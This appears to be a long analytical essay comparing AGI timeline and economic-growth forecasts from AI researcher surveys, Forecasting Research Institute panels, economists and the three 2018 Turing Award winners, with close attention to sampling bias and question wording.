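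The most useful way to test the influence of community would be to compare Asian-educated researchers who moved to America with those who stayed. If those who moved gave dates for AGI like their American colleagues', their present community would be the more likely influence, although people who expected later dates may have been more inclined to move. If they gave dates like their old classmates', early experience would be more likely. The 2016 results group people only by where they took their first degrees, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

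These surveys also reach few of the company researchers whose motives attract the most suspicion. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. In 2019, academics were more likely to reply than other researchers. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that people who go into AI, including academics, are more optimistic than others about what it can do. A survey that invites only AI researchers can't measure this difference, because it includes no one from outside the field.

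## Forecasting panels that compare professions

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that each asked superforecasters and experts from several fields the same questions, and the results appear to conflict. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In a larger panel that began in 2025, computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts. The projects used different questions and took place three years apart, but much of the conflict probably comes from how the institute chose the people in each group.

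### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted four months and closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. They debated their forecasts in teams, revised them over four stages and wrote out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good reasoning.

The institute asked when a single AI system would first be able to answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in about 100 hours of play, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which a hostile questioner tries to tell it from a human. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Both groups were very unsure, with the typical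 superforecaster's 90% range running from 2035 to 2120 and the typical expert's from 2029 to 2097.

The word "experts" is misleading here. Only 23 or 24 of them gave a date, and just nine of those specialised in AI. The others studied nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general. The nine AI specialists also had a median of 2046. So the 14-year gap is between people with a record of good forecasts and people who study catastrophes, and it is weak evidence about AI researchers as a profession.

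During the debate the superforecasters' dates drew closer together, and their standard deviation (a measure of spread) fell by 38%. The AI specialists' standard deviation rose by 35%, but there were only nine of them, too few to conclude that they were stubborn. For example, if nine people gave dates of 2035, 2038, 2040, 2043, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2070, and the last of them then moved to 2085, the standard deviation would rise by 35% and the median would stay at 2046. More than 30 superforecasters gave dates, so their convergence is probably real, but either good arguments or conformity could have caused it.

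After the tournament the institute asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, which it now defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a change in the world just as profound. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' 25%. Most participants had expected the Atari-playing system by 2060 or earlier, so they must have thought it would fall well short of AGI. Some also gave inconsistent answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, but 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. The experts' figures were higher, at 36% and 61%, but the change of wording moved them by more than the gap between the groups on either question.

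### Who sits on the newer panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years, with five or six questions a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, answered by 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most questions have a fixed date and published rules for settling them. Panellists forecast, for example, the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, and the share of ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. They give a median forecast, often with 25th and 75th percentiles, and explain their reasoning. Experts receive about $167 a survey, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

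Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists based on credentials:

| Profession | Where the names came from | Names listed | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Highly cited authors, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8.5%) |
| Economics | Highly cited authors on AI and technology, a US panel of leading economists, conference attendees | 773 | 66 (8.5%) |
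| Industry | Contributors to leading models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3.5%) |
| Policy | Research staff of institutions prominent in AI policy | 881 | 96 (10.9%) |

The institute invited experts for their credentials, then invited 172 more people whom those experts had recommended. It also reassigned people to the profession they currently worked in, so a well-known academic who had moved to an AI company counted as industry. That left 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Only 20 of the industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

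Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, and it has long worried about AI. The institute defined ties to the movement broadly, to include anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received money connected with the movement.

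Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones, and their headline results hardly changed. Weighting can correct the share of laboratory employees in the sample, but if the busiest or most secretive employees ignored the invitation, giving more weight to the colleagues who responded won't recover their opinions.

### The differences between professions

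Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on 68 forecasts and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen are weak evidence of real differences between professions, because the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, which the institute asked for several years and percentiles, so one accidental difference can show up several times. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff are optimistic.

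The groups were small, so the result rules out large differences but not moderate ones. With 76 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. In the panel's data, experts' forecasts of the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030 had a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points. If economists typically expected 18% and company staff 24%, the test could easily miss the difference. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons have limited power. They also ran the significance tests on unweighted answers, so the tests do not correct for the shortage of staff from leading laboratories. The questions were mostly about AI itself, not economic growth, where one might expect economists to differ more from the other groups.

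A moderate difference between professions would still explain very little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in experts' forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Suppose one economist expects 10% and another 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points around their own figure. The variance within each forecast is 100, and the variance between the two central figures is also 100, so each part accounts for half of the total. In the panel, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within people and 51% from disagreement between them. If two equally large professions had averages 0.45 standard deviations apart, that gap would account for only about 5% of the disagreement, and the rest would be between members of the same profession.

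The experts also disagreed in their written reasons. One thought there was wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Another quarter put the chance at 30% or less. Disagreement mattered more for distant dates, accounting for 35% of the variation in forecasts of working hours for 2025 and 47% for 2030. One would expect this if people agree on the current facts but have different theories of what happens next.

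### Superforecasters since 2022

Superforecasters and experts were also fairly close in LEAP's first surveys. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time, and superforecasters expected less progress than experts 26% of the time. Some of those gaps were large. The median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert thought 20%.

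In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when AGI would arrive. Conditional on arrival before 2100, the median date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. The three-year gap is trivial compared with the median expert's middle range, which ran from 2039 to 2065. But in the tournament, experts had expected AGI sooner than superforecasters did, and now the order was reversed. Superforecasters also expected AI to reliably complete long software tasks two years sooner than experts did.

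The tournament and the panel had different members and definitions, so the two sets of dates don't show how far anyone moved. Changes are easier to measure within the panel, where 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in 2025 and 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. The average expected rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, which closed about half the gap within nine months. The superforecasters had reason to reconsider, since both groups in the 2022 tournament had underestimated how fast AI would progress. They may also have moved towards the experts because the institute publishes each survey's results and panellists can compare themselves with one another.

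The institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives AGI dates for experts as a whole, not for each profession. The evidence that profession makes little difference comes from the 2025 questions, which covered narrower subjects, so economists and company staff could still differ by several years on when they expect AGI.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Murphy and colleagues originally reported one of the panel's most quoted results as the chances of rapid and slow AI progress, but the survey had asked a different question. In this first survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answers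 were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't imply a 55% chance of victory. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how the two can differ, using a panellist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, so the average vote share she expects is 0.2 × 90% plus 0.8 × 15%, or 30%. The institute's scoring rule penalises the square of each error, which makes 30% her best answer even though she believes the probability is 20%. If the rule penalised the absolute size of the error instead, her best answer would be 15%.

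Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can tell what the 23% means. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 to describe the figure as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote would give the institute something to score. Ezra Karger, a co-author, argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. That seems right for the comparison of professions, since this was one of 14 questions.

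Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. With no option for stagnation, the slow scenario may have made fast progress seem normal. One of the report's authors replied that, under the "best matching" wording, the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The programming part now looks less remote, since the evaluation group METR found in May 2026 that an Anthropic model had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take people about three hours.

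The 2026 question about AGI has a similar form, but the problem is less serious. The institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year when they will. Panelists are still forecasting their colleagues' opinions, so an economist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the others will take five years to agree that it exists should answer 2045.

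### Choosing people because they disagree

The institute's starkest contrast between groups came from a 2023 project about the risk of AI catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive. In this adversarial collaboration, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism.

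From the start to the end, the median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

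The two groups disagreed less about the next few years than about how long AI would take to far surpass humans and what to treat as normal. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of other species after humans arrived and gave more weight to long theoretical arguments. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock.

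Both sides said it would be very informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. This may be because people want to agree with their peers, or because they would take a change of mind among colleagues whose judgement they trust as evidence that something important had happened. The institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but hasn't tested it.

The institute selected the participants for their disagreement, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% can't show that AI specialists and superforecasters disagree as professions. If the institute had chosen 11 AI specialists at random, some would have been sceptics, as two of the specialists in the project were. The gap does show that people with opposite views can argue for weeks without converging.

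### Networks and credentials

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a February 2026 poll of people attending a summit on existential risk. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% or more. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The LEAP definition is stricter in that AI must excel in every non-physical occupation, but looser in that it ignores physical work, so it is hard to say how much of the 17-year gap between 2033 and 2050 comes from the difference in definitions.

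The attendees' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100 was 25%, the same figure the worried group in the 2023 project started with. The two groups came from much the same network, so the match provides little independent confirmation. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organisers invited people partly because they already agreed with a cluster of ideas, gave them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then polled them. The complaint was mainly about one of the risks the memos promoted, but selecting people for shared beliefs would also affect their estimates of when AGI will arrive.

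Such a network can also lead its members to state later dates. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled worrying that giving their true probabilities in a 2020 survey of AI safety researchers could make the community look a bit weird. The commenter gave them anyway, but had also noticed after two conversations that they had unintentionally given unusually low chances of transformative AI within ten years.

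If a network matters more than a profession, LEAP's four groups are the wrong ones to compare, because people with ties to effective altruism work in all of them. The results were stable after reweighting, but this is weak evidence that such ties make no difference, because the weighting only cut these people's share of the sample from 28% to 12%. If their AGI dates were on average 20 years earlier than everyone else's, that change would move the panel's average date by 16% of 20 years, or about three years, so even a difference that large could have gone unnoticed. Murphy and colleagues recorded which panellists had these ties, so they could compare people with and without them within each profession.

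## Economists and the growth forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists expected about as much progress in AI by 2030 as AI experts did. The two groups disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect growth. Many people think economists doubt that AGI is near, mainly because their growth forecasts look so ordinary. LEAP also found little difference between professions, but it asked little about growth.

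### The survey and its scenarios

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with academic economists from October 2025 to February 2026, and Open Philanthropy funded it. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for the best explanations, but not for accuracy.

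The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, describes the 69 as "leading economists", which overstates their standing. Only two came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates, and 63% had never published in one of the field's top five journals. Only about 3% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts contacted finished the survey. The economists who answered were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, so the researchers adjusted the weights for experience and continent.

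All participants read three descriptions, similar to LEAP's, of what AI might do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and finishes years of research in months or days. The researchers told participants to judge what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and to count an ability only if AI matched people on cost and reliability.

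The rapid scenario is close to most definitions of AGI, and stricter than some because it includes robots that can help in any home or factory. These are the average probabilities that each group gave:

| Scenario | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

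Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance by 2030, slightly more than superforecasters did and less than the 16% from AI experts. Neither 14% nor 16% amounts to a short timeline. The scenarios stop at 2030, so they don't show when economists think AGI becomes more likely than not. The forecasts are evidence against the idea that economists are unusually dismissive of fast progress in the next few years, although the sample had only 27 company staff, far fewer than LEAP's 76.

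Economists' forecasts varied widely around these averages. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. A quarter gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

### Growth with and without rapid progress

Participants also forecast inflation-adjusted growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. They gave an overall forecast based on everything they believed, and then a forecast for each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts, in percent a year, for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

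| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The often-quoted median growth forecast of 2.5% in every group applies to the years up to 2030, and is barely above the 2.4% average of 2021–2025. The economists surveyed were still more optimistic than most institutional forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared the 2.5% with nine forecasts by government agencies, international bodies and private firms. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the economists also forecast 2.5%, compared with 1.3% and 1.6% in the two official forecasts that extend that far.

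They also took the rapid scenario seriously. One extra point of growth a year would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than under their overall forecast. The median economist also expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, due to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023. These would be large changes, but each has a precedent in American history. None of the four groups forecast growth close to the 30% a year that some writers on advanced AI have thought possible.

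Economists and AI experts differ most in their growth forecasts for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid. The median forecast is 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. Most of the gap comes from the higher forecasts in each group. The lowest quarter of economists forecast 3.0% or less and the lowest quarter of AI experts 3.1% or less, but the top quarter of economists forecast 4.5% or more and the top quarter of AI experts 10% or more.

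### Arrival and effects

An economist could adopt a very short AI timeline and hardly change her growth forecast, so a 2.5% forecast doesn't imply that powerful AI is a long way off. For 2025–2029, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities of the three scenarios gives about 2.5%. If economists doubled the chance of rapid progress to 28% and cut the other two in proportion, the result would rise only to about 2.6%. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise it only to 3.3%.

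The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that forecasters who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about the AI, not the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of economists' forecasts, much as the LEAP researchers had, but into four parts. Each economist had given a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth, both overall and after rapid progress, and the researchers fitted a curve to each set. Since an overall forecast is a mixture of worlds with and without rapid progress, they could work out what each person must believe about the worlds without it. They then pooled everyone's curves. For growth up to 2030, the variance came from these sources:

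| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about growth within a scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, not about how fast it will progress.

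The method could have produced the opposite answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, against 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth, against 2.4% otherwise. For this pair, disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement within scenarios for 3%. Among real economists, disagreement within scenarios accounted for more, because they thought rapid progress would raise growth only a little.

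The finding is therefore about where disagreement over growth comes from, and people could easily mistake it for agreement about AI. Suppose two economists agree that rapid progress would add one point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their expected growth rates differ by only 0.3 points, although they disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. If instead both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one thinks it would add one point and the other eight, their expected growth rates differ by about a full point. The 0.3% in the table is compatible with wide disagreement over the scenarios because that disagreement hardly affects the growth forecasts.

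"The effects of capable AI" is also a loose description of the 16.1%. About two thirds of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, which the researchers combined, so it includes disagreement about trade, ageing, immigration and everything else that affects growth. Economists do differ more about the rapid scenario. The published shares imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points in their central forecasts for it, compared with about 0.5 for the other two combined.

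Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who accept the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it. The method would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers think this matters little, because the written answers that departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring about robotics, but it gives less reason to think people imagined AI going equally far beyond the threshold, which could matter a great deal for growth in 2050.

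### Whether the profession makes economists cautious

According to the identity account, economists expect modest growth because of how their profession trains and rewards them. In the standard textbook model, a new technology raises the level of output once, and then growth returns to its old rate. A technology that makes every worker 10% more productive over ten years adds about one point a year to growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Someone trained on this model will tend to ask when the boost from AI will end. Some forecasters in the survey reasoned this way, comparing AI to the information technology boom of the late 1990s and expecting a temporary gain in growth.

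Growth in rich countries stayed steady through the arrival of railways, electricity and computers, which encourages the same habit. The incentive to publish may add to it, though the survey didn't measure this. An economist who wants a journal to accept an estimate of AI's effects needs data to fit a model to, and the data cover only existing AI. An estimate for AGI is much harder to defend to a referee.

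Some of the results fit the identity account. Economists agreed with one another more than AI experts did. The middle half of their overall growth forecasts for the late 2040s ran from 2.0% to 3.0%, compared with 2.1% to 5.5% for AI experts. Either shared training or pressure to conform would produce that pattern. The economists' forecasts also fell somewhat when the researchers reweighted them to match the group they had invited, which was more experienced and more North American than the group that responded. Perhaps years in the profession make people more cautious. But the reweighting changed experience and continent together, and North American machine-learning researchers also used to give later dates than their colleagues elsewhere.

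Economists, however, aren't alone in expecting past trends to continue. Superforecasters, whom the researchers chose for accuracy rather than economic training, gave the same overall growth forecasts as economists. They were also the only group whose main reason was the historical growth trend, though economists often mentioned it too.

Economists and the public made fairly similar overall forecasts for growth and employment, but they differed far more on what governments should do. In particular, 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. If belonging to the profession shapes opinions about AI, it seems to affect views on policy more than expectations.

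The survey's design may partly explain why the groups agreed. Participants entered their forecasts on screens that prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues worry that people stayed too close to those figures, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has never thought about GDP growth and sees on a chart that it has recently been 2.4% will probably not answer 6%. Economists already know the figure, so the chart would affect them least. It could have pulled everyone else towards the economists' answer and hidden a real effect of economists' training.

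Researchers could test this by hiding the chart from a randomly chosen half of participants. If economists' answers stayed the same while AI experts' rose, the identity account would look much stronger. But anchoring can't explain everything, because the same people forecast growth well away from the recent trend in the rapid scenario, and AI experts' forecasts were more than double the trend.

### Bottlenecks, slow adoption and market prices

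Readers can judge the reasons economists gave for their forecasts without asking about their motives. The most common explanation for modest growth was that people take a long time to use new technology well. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have measurable effects on productivity. Economists also cited shortages of energy, chips and data centres. One said, "Power plants and robots need to be built first."

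A bottleneck is a part of the work that AI can't speed up, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Suppose AI makes half of all work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half as it was. What used to take 100 hours now takes 50.5, so output per hour almost doubles. Spread over twenty years, that adds about 3.5% a year, after which the gains stop. If AI speeds up 95% of work instead, the 100 hours shrink to about 6, output rises nearly seventeenfold, and growth over the twenty years is about 15% a year. (The example assumes that people go on wanting the same mix of goods and services.)

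The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much work stays out of AI's reach. Bottlenecks are a good argument for modest growth in the slow and moderate scenarios, but a weaker one in the rapid scenario, which supposes that AI and robots surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The time it takes to build factories and power stations could hold growth down until 2030. It is harder to see why it would do so for another fifteen or twenty years, yet the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario barely rises, from 3.3% in the late 2020s to 3.5% in the late 2040s.

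Economists can also forecast low growth because they expect AI to be very capable, so a reader who sees only the number might mistake them for sceptics. One economist wrote that in the rapid scenario people might lose control of AI or of global stability, and that a catastrophe could reduce growth to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute lists war, social unrest and people leaving the workforce among the other reasons economists gave for low growth after rapid progress.

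Some economists also argue from market prices. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so it takes a higher interest rate to persuade them to save. In a common textbook model, the interest rate after inflation equals a small allowance for impatience, say 1%, plus the expected growth of consumption per person. The rate would be about 3% if investors expected 2% growth, and about 16% if they expected 15% growth to begin soon, which is far more than any US government bond pays. Investors lose money when they are wrong, as does Bryan Caplan, an economist who has bet his own money on AI questions.

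Bond prices are limited evidence about future growth because they reflect what investors expect, and investors may have learned to expect steady growth from the same history as economists. An investor who is sure that everyone else is wrong would also need a great deal of money and patience to move the price of government debt. The share prices of AI companies are an even worse guide to growth. One economist in the survey pointed out that the leading companies are closely matched and may compete away their profits. Most of the benefit would then go to people who use AI, so AI could transform the economy without making these companies especially valuable.

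### A divided discipline

Economists' published estimates of AI's effects, reviewed by Karger and colleagues, are much further apart than the survey medians suggest. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. At the high end, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. At that rate output per worker would double about every four years, although wages would collapse unless governments redistributed income. Among the estimates in between, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the annual gain in total factor productivity at 0.5 to 1.3 points.

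Acemoglu and Korinek were answering different questions. Acemoglu considered the tasks that existing AI can affect and judged that most were either low in value or beyond what AI could yet do reliably. Korinek assumed that AGI had arrived. In earlier work with Philip Trammell, also an author of the survey, he reviewed models in which AI automates research as well as production. In these models, higher output funds more AI research, which raises output again, so growth keeps speeding up. Acemoglu could be right about the next few years and Korinek right about a later period. Neither estimate includes a date for AGI, so it is a mistake to quote Acemoglu's figure as an economist's prediction that AGI is far off.

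The existence of both estimates counts against a strong version of the identity account. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of the profession's new work, issued Korinek's paper on growth after AGI and his review with Trammell, so an economist can evidently work on explosive growth and remain part of the profession.

But most economists expect much less growth than Korinek does. In the rapid scenario, which is close to what he assumes, three quarters of them still forecast no more than 4.5% growth for the late 2040s. The 90th percentile of their pooled distributions for that scenario was 8.4%, less than half of Korinek's figure. Either most economists have good reasons to think that his model leaves out important bottlenecks, or they have trouble taking in a premise so far from anything they have studied. Their written answers support the first explanation, but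 they may have come up with those reasons after settling on a number.

### Signs that economists are changing their minds

In February 2026, LEAP asked its own panel a shorter version of the same questions, and its economists expected faster progress than those in the larger survey. Their median probability was 20% for the rapid scenario, against 10%, and 25% for the slow scenario, against 40%. Karger and colleagues cite this as early evidence that several groups may be expecting powerful AI sooner. The panel answered during a few weeks at the end of the larger survey's five-month run, so its members had seen more recent AI systems than most of the other participants.

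The two groups differed in eminence as well as in when they were surveyed. LEAP's economists had a median of 2,200 citations when they joined, while 42% of those in the larger survey had fewer than 1,000. If seniority made economists dismiss rapid progress, LEAP's panel should have given it a lower probability than the larger survey did, but it gave a higher one. Wording may also have contributed, if the February questions kept the vote-share format that LEAP first used. Members of the public gave the rapid scenario almost the same median in both surveys, 19% and 20%. This would be expected if economists had followed the news more closely than the public, but also if only the choice of economists had changed.

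The growth forecasts changed much less. Economists in both samples expected 2.5% growth up to 2030. Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's economists expected 3.0% in those years, slightly less than the 3.3% in the larger survey, but their forecast for the late 2040s was about half a point higher. If economists are revising their views, they are doing so much more about AI than about the economy.

The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show why any one economist changed their mind. But the written answers suggest what would persuade economists about growth. Participants whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population, political trouble and other things that slow growth. Economists with ordinary forecasts often agreed that AI could matter most in research. One expected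 a moderate effect in every scenario, except on scientific discovery, where faster AI progress "would be a game changer". By that reasoning, evidence that AI was speeding up discovery across many industries should change economists' growth forecasts more than another benchmark record.

The median economist's 80% range for growth in 2025–2029 ran from 1.0% to 4.0% overall, and from 1.2% to 5.5% if AI progressed rapidly. Growth of 3% is well within both ranges, so the official figures that come out in 2030 may do little to show which economists were right about AI.

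## How Hinton, Bengio and LeCun came to differ

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, which Fortune (2023) describes as computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their research on neural networks. That research led to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio concluded that human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human level.

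The three men share a field, a method and a prize but have had different employers, so they offer a small natural comparison of how jobs and careers affect predictions of when AGI will arrive. In the table below, Hinton's estimates come from *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a 2023 compilation of his interviews and posts, and Bengio's come from his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. LeCun's come from Fortune (2025), Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* and Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

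| When | Who | Estimate of human-level AI | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023, from memory | Hinton | 20 to 50 years in one interview, 30 to 50 or longer in another | Google |
| March 2023 | Hinton | 20 years or less | Google |
| May 2023 | Hinton | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Had just left Google |
| Before 2023, from memory | Bengio | Decades to centuries | University of Montreal |
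| 2023 | Bengio | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | University of Montreal |
| February 2025 | LeCun | Scaling up language models won't reach it | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| February 2026 | LeCun | Years away, and language models are a dead end | Founder of AMI Labs |
| June 2026 | LeCun | Not next year, and language models are a "slow way" | Executive chairman of AMI Labs |

Hinton and Bengio stated their previous estimates of when AGI would arrive only after they had changed their minds, and Hinton's two accounts of his previous estimate differ slightly. LeCun's statements contain no year because he mostly talks about which method will work.

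### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their dates

Hinton told the New York Times that he left Google, after more than a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. In another interview that week, the first reason he gave was his age. He was 75 and had begun to forget things when he programmed. But he had already shortened his timeline while he worked for Google. In March 2023 he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that he wouldn't completely rule out five. In May, two days after news of his departure broke, he gave a similar range of 5 to 20 years.

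Google was selling AI, so it had little reason to object if an employee said powerful AI was near, but more reason if he said AI might take control from people. Hinton remarked that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving. His job may therefore have restrained his warnings, but it probably had little effect on his estimate of when AGI would arrive.

Hinton explained the change by comparing language models with the brain, which he had long assumed was better at learning. GPT-4 had about a trillion connections by his estimate, and a human brain has about a hundred trillion, yet GPT-4 seemed to know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person. If that is right, each of the model's connections holds roughly 100,000 times as much knowledge as one of the brain's. He inferred that backpropagation, the training method he helped popularise, may be a better way of learning than the brain's. He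 also pointed out that 10,000 copies of a model can each study different data and then share everything they learn, which people can't do. The figure of a thousand times is a guess, and knowing many facts is different from being able to do a job.

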